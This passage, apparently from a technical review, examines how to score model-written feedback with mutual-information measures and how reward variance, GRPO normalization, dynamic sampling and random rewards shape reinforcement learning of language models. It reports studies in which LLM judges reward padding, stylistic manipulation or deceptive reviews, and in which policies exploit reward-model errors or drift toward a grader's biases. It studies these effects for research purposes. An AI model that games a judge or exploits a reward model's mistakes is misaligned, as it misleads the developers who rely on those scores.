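GEM works much like GPPM, except that the model computes the second review's probability twice, once with the first review in the prompt and once without it. A version called GEM-S includes the paper's abstract both times, so the score measures only what the first review adds beyond the abstract.

Xu and colleagues compared these scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for a GPT-4o judge. The judge did worse when the researchers replaced human reviews of ICLR papers with reviews that a model had written from the abstract alone. Its scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM-S scores fell by 0.57. Adding the same empty sentences to every review also raised the judge's scores, by 0.11 standard deviations, but not GEM's.

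A reviewer can still earn a high GEM score by repeating what a paper's authors say about their own work. Several large models outscored human reviewers on both GEM and GEM-S. Human reviewers scored highest only when both prompts also included the strengths and weaknesses that the authors had stated. GEM also needs some human-written reviews for comparison. If GPT-4o wrote all the comparison reviews, it might receive the top score simply because its own reviews resemble them.

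Because GEM needs token probabilities, it doesn't work with commercial models that keep them hidden. PromptNCE asks a model for probabilities in words:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) \approx \log \hat P(y \mid x,\, S \cup \{\text{other}\}) - \log \hat P(y).$$

Given $x$ and a short list $S$ of possible outputs that includes $y$, the model divides the probability among the listed outputs and an "other" option. Without that option, the listed outputs would share all the probability, which would inflate the estimate. In response to a separate prompt, the model estimates how common $y$ is overall.

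Woodrow and Piech tested PromptNCE on 500 pairs from each of three datasets where human answers supply the true probabilities. Its estimates' rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. On two of the datasets, the main weakness was the model's poor estimates of how common each output was. Woodrow and Piech propose the method for evaluation rather than training, and they did not test it on texts written to raise the score.

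### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid estimating the probability of a text altogether. They ask a model whether two texts appear to come from the same source. If it can tell matched pairs from mismatched ones, the texts must carry information about their sources. The measure, TVD-MI, takes its name from total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

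$$\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\left|p(x,y)-p(x)p(y)\right| \;\geq\; \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1.$$

The left side compares matched pairs, which have probability $p(x,y)$, with pairs drawn from unrelated sources. The right side is the estimate, where TPR is the share of matched pairs the model recognizes and TNR is the share of mismatched pairs it rejects. With stock reviews, the model might label 60% of both matched and mismatched pairs "same source", so the estimate would be 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. By the same formula, the lenient judge in the worked example scores 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, where 1 is perfect.

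Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini translate, summarize or review texts from ten datasets in about 30 ways each. Some instructions asked for faithful work, others for lazy or deceptive work. TVD-MI separated good-faith from problematic work by more than half a standard deviation in all ten datasets. When the same model judged which of two texts was better without seeing the source, it did so in only four. In peer review, it preferred the problematic reviews by 1.69 standard deviations.

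However, TVD-MI was weakest on peer review, the task closest to evaluator feedback. For a single paper, a pair of faithful reviews outscored a pair containing a problematic one only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is because the average scores were close. Faithful reviews averaged 0.901, low-effort ones 0.894, and reviews that misreported the paper's results 0.893. Human reviews averaged only 0.818, perhaps because all the others came from one model and resembled each other.

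Adding artificial character patterns to summaries raised TVD-MI scores slightly, but the measure still separated faithful from problematic work better than a judge did. Robertson and Koyejo did not test the more obvious attack of packing a text with details from the source, useful or not, so that it overlaps with any other text about that source.

### One framework and a common test

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, show that GPPM, GEM and TVD-MI are variations on one formula. They start from the ratio

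$$r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is how many times likelier two texts are to occur together than they would be if they were unrelated. Averaging a function $f(r)$ over unrelated pairs gives a family of measures. Choosing $f(r) = r\log r$ gives ordinary mutual information, the target of GEM and GPPM, while $f(r) = \tfrac12|r-1|$ gives the total-variation version. A designer also chooses how to estimate the quantity, whether to compare tokens, individual claims or whole texts, and whether to use token probabilities or a model's answers to questions.

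This scheme led the team to a new measure, which applies the TVD-MI idea to individual claims. A model splits another review of the same work, $y$, into separate claims and checks which of them the review $x$ supports. It does the same with a review of unrelated work, $y^-$, and the score is the difference in support $T$:

$$S = T(x,y) - T(x,y^-).$$

Stock remarks tend to support claims in both reviews equally, so they cancel out.

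The framework also gives a precise reason why these measures should be hard to game. Rewriting a review without consulting the work again can't add information about the work (the data-processing inequality). If the estimation error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, such rewriting can raise the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't apply if the writer goes back to the work for more details, and nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ becomes for texts unlike the model's training data.

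The team ran two kinds of test on reviews, summaries and answers from seven datasets. In 37 degradation tests, which removed or corrupted content, the score should have fallen. In 30 manipulation tests, which changed the style, padding or tone, it should not have risen. The table also gives rank correlations with human ratings on two sets of peer grading.

| Measure | Correlation, set 1 | Correlation, set 2 | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
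|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, whole texts | 0.29 | 0.04 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, by claim | 0.20 | 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

The judges agreed best with people, but superficial changes usually raised their scores. The zeros in the last column need careful reading, because a measure that barely responds to anything would also pass every manipulation test. That may partly explain the result for whole-text TVD-MI, which failed to detect 15 of the degradations. The claim-level result is more convincing because that version detected nearly all the degradations, though it agreed less well with human ratings than the judges did.

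In one of the tests GEM failed, a model reorganized ICLR reviews without adding facts. The rewriting raised GEM scores by 0.07 standard deviations and the GPT-5-mini judge's scores by 0.17. All the manipulations were fixed in advance, whereas training would keep pushing a policy toward changes that raise its score.

### Specificity and the swap test

Researchers can also label feedback directly through content coding, in which people or models sort comments into categories according to written definitions. Learning Commons, which publishes tools for checking feedback to students, provides a coding scheme for specificity. Coders judge whether a comment refers to the student's own idea, wording or evidence, or is a stock phrase that could apply to any response. They also judge whether the comment reflects an accurate understanding of the work, and whether it addresses something the student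 never wrote.

Coding is easy to interpret and needs no second review, but it relies on the coder's judgment of what "could apply to any response". The swap test is a blind version of the rough check of moving a comment to another response to the same prompt. A judge decides whether the comment fits the response without knowing whether the pairing is genuine. A simple score is the share of genuine pairings that fit minus the share of swapped pairings that fit. If "clear, comprehensive and helpful" fits 90% of both, it scores zero. This is the TVD-MI calculation with the response in place of a second review.

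Lu and colleagues swapped in reviews of different papers, which is an easier test because the topic alone can expose the swap. A case study by Woodrow and Piech comes closer to the harder test. For each of 100 programming students, they used a teacher's summary of what the student understood and a summary that could describe any student. They scored each summary by how well it identified the student's code among other students' attempts.

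PromptNCE scored the teacher's summary higher in 88% of comparisons that used the code the teacher had seen, and in 74% of those that used the student's later code. GEM, run on a small model, did so in 27% and 18%, so it usually scored the generic summary higher. GEM's good results on peer review evidently don't extend to every kind of text, and developers would need to check any of these measures on their own feedback before relying on it.

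A critique can pass a swap test and still be incorrect or unhelpful. A summary that mentions an unusual variable name would identify a student's program without describing what she understands. A critique can also quote a response accurately and draw the wrong conclusion. When Xu, Lu and colleagues reversed the verdicts of reviews but kept their topics and structure, whole-text TVD-MI scores did not fall significantly on two of the peer-review datasets.

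A useful critique can also fail the swap test. If every answer in a group says that water boils at 100 °C on Everest, the critique "gives the sea-level boiling point" fits them all equally well, even though it identifies the error that training should correct.

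## The view that undiscriminating grades teach the model little

If templated feedback teaches a policy little, the main harm is that developers pay for responses and grades that barely change the policy, rather than that it learns bad behavior. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this view in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, where they prove how slowly a policy improves when its rewards are too similar.

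### Reward variance and accuracy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues argue that they should also look at reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, this is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

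where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses that the policy writes independently. In other words, take two responses that the policy is likely to write, square the difference between their rewards, average over many such pairs, and halve the result.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a judge that gives bad answers an 8 and good ones a 9 is as accurate as a judge that gives them a 1 and a 10. But if half of the answers are good, the first judge's reward variance is 0.25 and the second's is 20.25.

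Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without making the reward model any better. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, using the spread of rewards across all prompts. The comparison then depends on the share of each model's spread that falls between responses to the same prompt.

### Why a flat reward gives the policy no direction

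Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the expected update is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. If the reward is always the same number $c$, this becomes

$$c\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the policy can't make every response more likely. Grading every response 10 out of 10 therefore teaches it no more than grading every response zero.

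*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a GRPO group with identical rewards produces no reward-driven update, even when every response in it is unsafe. In that study, GRPO training on 30 prompts achieved nothing, while training on 1,000 prompts worked. Uniform groups are a plausible explanation, but the study didn't count them.

When the rewards differ slightly, the expected gradient is small. Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

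$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}.$$

If the expected reward is the height of a landscape and the model's weights are a position on it, low reward variance makes the ground nearly level in every direction, including toward much better responses.

A nearly level start would do little harm if the ground soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues proved that it can't do so quickly, because low variance also limits the higher-order derivatives that would let the slope grow. Their Theorem 1 concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that it takes for the expected reward on any prompt to rise by an amount $\gamma$:

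$$t_\gamma \ge C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r(x',y)]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The expression in brackets is the reward variance for the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts $S$. If this average falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows by a factor of 10. The bound applies whichever reward function developers use to measure improvement, so it limits gains in true quality as well as in the judge's marks.

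The theorem covers ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and rewards between −1 and 1. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the strength of the drift penalty, the maximum response length and the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its weights. $C$ shrinks with the square of the response length, so the bound is far too loose to predict actual training times, but it shows how the minimum time scales with variance. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that high variance leads to fast learning. *MMR1* (2025) comes closer to that by proving that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm called REINFORCE, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

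Theorem 2 shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to write, so the policy can take arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement in true quality. They also construct a reward model that gives a high reward to one excellent response, $y^*$, and misorders almost everything else. Its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, yet the policy improves in a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^*\mid x)$.

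This proof assumes exact gradients, a weak drift penalty, and a simpler "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. The initial policy must also have a reasonable chance of writing $y^*$. If that chance is one in a billion, training is impractically slow even with the "fast" reward model. In the general version of the theorem, slow and fast reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy, so accuracy isn't harmful in itself. Razin and colleagues still consider it desirable, because a policy can exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes if training goes on long enough.

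### Testing the theory on real reward models

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human judgments are expensive, so they treated scores from a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of each response. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by dividing ArmoRM's rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The table shows five of the seven reward sources.

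| Reward source | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken rewards raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Even unaltered ArmoRM, which defined true quality in this experiment, raised it less than one of the less accurate models did over the first couple of epochs. With longer training, though, true quality leveled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes began to fall.

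After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28 with the increase in true quality. However, these figures come from only a few reward models, and in repeat experiments the correlation between variance and the increase in true quality fell to 0.41 with a smaller policy, and to 0.26 when the researchers also fine-tuned that policy on the reward models' training data. They attribute the last result to the reward models having similar variances, which made variance less predictive of the increase.

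The shrunken reward model is also a favorable test for the theory, because dividing rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts nearly removes those prompts from training. This experiment used RLOO, which compares each reward with those of the policy's other responses but doesn't divide by their spread. GRPO does, so it would largely cancel the factor of 1,000. Razin and colleagues used GRPO in a different experiment.

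That other experiment compared four public reward models on several policies of up to about 3 billion parameters. (The largest model in the study, with 8 billion, was a reward model.) The best reward model varied from one policy to another, which the paper's Theorem 3 predicts can happen, because reward variance counts only the responses that a policy is likely to write. If a reward model singles out a response that one policy often writes and another almost never does, it can teach the first policy quickly and the second hardly at all. High variance also wasn't enough by itself. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise accordingly.

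By the same logic, a judge can become less useful as the policy improves. A judge that only separates fluent answers from garbled ones helps at the start of training, but once all the answers are fluent, it gives them the same mark.

### One stray mark in a group of eight

Suppose that a policy trained with GRPO writes eight answers to the Everest question and the judge gives every one an 8. Every advantage is zero. Now suppose that one answer gets a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt7/8$, or about 0.331, so the advantages are

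$$\frac{9-8.125}{0.331}\approx 2.65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8-8.125}{0.331}\approx -0.38.$$

The answer with the 9 might be the only one to give the correct 70 °C, or all eight might say 100 °C and the judge might have given the 9 by mistake. The advantages are the same in both cases. They would also be the same if the 9 were an 8.1 or a 10, because the formula divides out the size of the gap.

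This makes for a large update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when rewards take only two values, the GRPO update for a prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $k$ of the $G$ responses get the higher reward. The vectors $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that would make the higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses more likely. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split of eight responses and 0.33 when a single response stands out. A single slip therefore gets about two-thirds of the weight of the clearest possible division between good and bad answers.

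The main objection to the view that undiscriminating grades teach the model little is that GRPO enlarges small differences in reward. Nearly uniform grading can therefore produce full-sized updates in directions unrelated to quality. The theorems don't cover this case, because they describe what happens when small differences remain small.

Such slips may be common, since even the most consistent judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested often changed their grade for the same response. If a judge gives its most common grade 75% of the time and grades eight equally good responses independently, it will give all eight that grade in about 10% of groups ($0.75^8$). Nearly all the other groups will produce updates that are just noise. A judge run without randomness would slip less often, though small differences in wording could still change its grades.

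*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the response's true quality plus random noise with variance $\tau^2$. After GRPO's division, the share of a group's reward variance that reflects quality is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\tau^2}.$$

If real quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 marks and the noise has one of 0.5, only about 26% of the variance comes from real quality. Without the division, the proportion of noise would be the same, but groups with tightly clustered marks would have less influence on training.

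The same study tested this by removing the division when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative-writing score on another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference, as one would expect if noisy rewards were the problem. GPT-4o judged the chat results, so part of the gain could reflect its preferences.

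The same problem occurs when training image generators. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses the term "illusory advantage" for cases where a reward model gives a group of images almost identical scores and normalization magnifies the gaps. Training then optimizes the generator for these tiny differences, which leads to reward hacking.

Averaging over more graders reduces noise, but GRPO can undo some of the benefit. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, the reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. When only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one of 40 people named the item or all 40 did. The study describes this fortyfold amplification as a worst case. One training run with these averaged rewards went badly wrong, but another, with a different model and a control on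 length, trained normally.

Defenders of the view can reply that random errors tend to cancel out. If the judge's errors are unrelated to a response's content, they push the policy in a different direction on each prompt, and it drifts without learning much (although some models have changed in consistent ways even when trained on random rewards). Razin and colleagues warn against simply scaling up low-variance rewards, because this amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. When they tried it in preliminary experiments, the results followed the same trends as before.

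### Discarding tied groups

Many developers discard tied groups. The best-known method is dynamic sampling, part of *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for problems whose answers a program can check. As a policy improves, it gets every answer right on more prompts, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the update. DAPO drops every prompt on which the answers are all correct or all wrong, and samples new ones until the batch is full. The researchers added dynamic sampling last, after several other changes, and it raised their model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

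How much this discards depends on the task. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would tie. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to assess image quality, 15.75% of groups tied.

Tied groups can be worth removing even though their advantages are zero, because the drift penalty and the bonus developers often add for varied output (an entropy bonus) still change the policy when the reward doesn't. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, sorted prompts by reward variance and measured how strongly each part of the training objective affected the policy. The reward's effect grew with the variance, while the effects of the penalty and bonus stayed the same. The researchers argue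 that low reward variance therefore leads to "template collapse", in which the policy's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the prompt.

If they are right, undiscriminating feedback can make the policy's writing templated, which is worse than teaching it little. Their rewards came from games, mathematics and other tasks with automatic scoring, so the effect has yet to be tested with LLM judges. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training only on 190 mathematics problems with constant rewards mainly kept the policy near its starting point.

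Discarding ties costs extra computation, because the policy has to write responses that the developers never use. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

responses. That is 3 responses for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 20 at a success rate of 5%, and 100 at 1%. In *MR-IQA-2*, dynamic sampling required 1.87 times as many responses and made each epoch about 40% longer. It raised the model's correlation with reference quality scores by less than 0.01, and the researchers went back to plain GRPO. The DAPO team counters that extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long responses usually take up most of the generation time. In their own test, dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner.

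Dynamic sampling can also affect what the policy learns. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on prompts the policy usually fails, dynamic sampling strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push toward the rare correct ones. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy with dynamic sampling peaked around step 75, and training without it later reached higher accuracy.

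An option that takes less compute is to drop low-variance prompts without replacing them. When Wang and colleagues did this on Sokoban, a puzzle game, each training step took 26–41% less time. Across four tasks, success rates rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. With GRPO, the changes ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 9.

Newer methods try to avoid generating tied groups. *ThinkPrior* (2026) and *LEEPS* (2026) choose prompts that are likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) stops sampling once the policy gets an answer right, and if every attempt fails, it substitutes a correct answer from earlier in training. Other methods, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys, extract a signal from tied groups, for example from how uncertain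 the policy was about each token. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit on a rubric, so fewer responses tie.

Filtering out groups of answers that all get the same reward is much riskier with an LLM judge than with a program that checks answers. If a reliable program gives every answer the same reward, the answers are all right or all wrong, but a lenient judge may have failed to tell good answers from bad ones. Filtering then removes the prompts on which the judge is worst at telling answers apart, and the policy's mistakes there go uncorrected.

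The groups that remain may be worse. If a judge gives every response an 8, except for a random 5% that it mistakenly gives a 9, groups of eight will tie 66% of the time, as often as on a mathematics problem that the policy solves 5% of the time. Dynamic sampling can't distinguish the two cases. In both, it will generate about three times as many groups to fill each batch, but with this judge, every group it keeps will contain a mistaken 9.

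Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in FrozenLake, a game in which the player sometimes slides in an unintended direction. Selecting prompts with high reward variance helped when up to half of the moves were random. The benefit disappeared when 80–100% were random, because much of the variation in reward came from luck.

### Choosing the best of several responses

A judge that gives nearly identical grades can still be useful if developers don't train on them. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes $N$ responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this kind of selection. A judge that always gives the best response 8.01 and the others 8.00 will pick correctly every time, although a policy trained on those scores with RLOO would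 learn almost nothing.

Ties are still a problem because the choice among the top-scoring responses is then arbitrary. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* evaluated a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, since much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Choosing by score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that figure from 21% to 61%, so the judge could evidently make some distinctions that its scores did not show.

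### Whether the surviving differences are signal or noise

The effect of training on templated grades depends on why the grades vary. If the occasional half mark reflects real quality, GRPO's normalization amplifies that faint signal into a useful one, so a judge that almost always gives an 8 could still train the policy well. If the half marks are random, the policy learns little, as this view predicts. But if they follow a consistent preference, such as a liking for longer answers, the policy learns that preference instead.

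Developers can estimate the random part by grading the same response repeatedly. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) does this by varying the judge's task in ways that preserve its meaning. Any spread in the scores must then be the judge's error, which is a problem for GRPO when it is large compared with the real differences within a group. But repeated grading can't separate quality from the judge's taste. If a judge always adds half a mark for length, the resulting gap will look as stable as a real difference in quality.

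## The view that training follows the model's habits and the grader's tastes

If grades carry little information about quality, training can still reinforce whatever the policy already tends to do or whatever the grader favors. On this view, templated feedback is worse than a waste of money, because a policy that has learned the wrong behavior can look well trained.

### When the grader approves everything

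In the simplest case, developers fine-tune the policy on approved responses and the grader approves them all, so the policy trains on its own output. If it trained on unlimited responses, sampled the way it normally writes, the average update would be zero, for the same reason that a constant reward gives no average update. Real training differs because the samples are small and developers often change how the policy samples.

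Training a policy on small samples of its own answers reduces their diversity. Suppose the policy gives the correct boiling point on Everest 20% of the time and 100 °C otherwise. In each round, it writes ten answers and is trained to give each answer as often as it appears among the ten. There is an 11% chance that none of the first ten is correct, in which case the policy never gives the right answer again. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, accuracy stays at 20%, but after ten rounds the chance that two of the policy's answers differ falls from 32% to about 11%. Eventually the policy gives only one answer, which has a 20% chance of being correct. Real fine-tuning doesn't match the sample this closely, so diversity would fall more slowly.

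Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, observed a related decline in OPT-125M, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement training set, fine-tuned on that, and repeated the process. Its perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28, meaning that it assigned that text a lower probability. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round prevented most of the damage. The experiment tested ordinary text prediction rather than question answering, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

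Developers also often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words even likelier. If an answer depends on a single word and the policy normally gives it 80% of the time, it appears 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. If developers train the policy to match those samples and repeat the process, it gives that answer 94% of the time after two rounds and 98% after three. This improves accuracy when the common answer is right, but when the common answer is wrong, as with 100 °C, it nearly eliminates the correct one.

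Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of the fortunate case in *Spurious Rewards*. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for giving the most common answer among 64 of its earlier attempts. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 27.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

A lenient filter is better than none if every invalid response has the same chance of passing. With the judge from the mutual-information example, which accepts 96% of valid responses and 75% of invalid ones, a policy that learns to match the approved set would go from 50% valid responses to 56% after one round and about 77% after five. In Jain and colleagues' study, however, some invalid comments got past every judge. Each round of filtering would make an error that always passes more common, even relative to valid responses,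 because this judge rejects 4% of those.

### Rewards from a coin toss

The best-known evidence that training can change a policy without informative feedback comes from the same study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems, changing only the rule that determined whether the reward was 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

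| Response receives a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Models from two other families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, gained little or got worse under random rewards.

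Much of Qwen's gain came from a habit it already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It answered 61% of problems correctly when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the model start each solution with "Let's solve this using Python" produced a gain of 15 points without any training.

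The habit of using code helps only some models. An OLMo 2 model used code in 98% of its solutions, but its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% without it, so reinforcing the habit would have made the model worse.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

When a coin toss decides the reward, training discourages correct solutions as often as it encourages them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why these effects don't cancel out.

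#### Clipping

GRPO limits how far one batch of responses can move a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, the usual limit, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores updates that would lower it further but still applies those that would raise it. With random rewards, this on average pulls the token back towards its earlier probability. But a token that starts above 83% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it past 100%. It can therefore be pulled back up after a large fall but is never pulled back down after a rise, so over many updates the policy's most likely choices become even more likely.

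When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady rise in accuracy and code use disappeared, and different runs went up or down by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that runs with the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

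That calculation is weaker evidence than their training runs. The ordinary part has a random sign, so it tends to cancel out over many updates, whereas even a small bias builds up. The runs had conflicting results, which is less surprising if the outcome of unclipped training depends heavily on luck.

#### Contaminated benchmarks

Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen never completed a problem correctly.

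The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that neither model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards produced at best small, unstable gains. (The correct reward gave partial credit for close answers because exact decimal answers were too rare.) Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on AIME, a mathematics competition. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but none of the substitutes for correct rewards raised it by more than 4.5 points on the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data.

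Some of the apparent gain also came from a low starting score. Qwen's base model scored much lower with its official chat format than without it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement only brought the model back to its score without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the score a model gets from a few worked examples in its prompt.

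Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They identified layers that seemed to trigger the recall of stored answers, and could raise or lower Qwen's score on contaminated problems by adjusting neurons in those layers. However, they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what they set out to show, since a model could also start solving a problem by switching to a better method.

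#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped a version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although the run later collapsed. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have been contaminated, didn't show similar gains. But they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama model's base model and its teacher, so this isn't a clean test.

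They propose that a stronger model suffers less from random rewards because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. If $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, they define the damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but didn't. On average this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

In a group of 16, the damage is 4 when half of the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But $n(G-n)/G$ is also the entire advantage that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards, so random rewards remove all of the useful signal on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why a strong model loses less, but not why its accuracy rises.

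#### Participation trophies

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that the outcome of training depends on abilities the model has but doesn't reliably use, and on what the prompt brings out. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards, 16 times.

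| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
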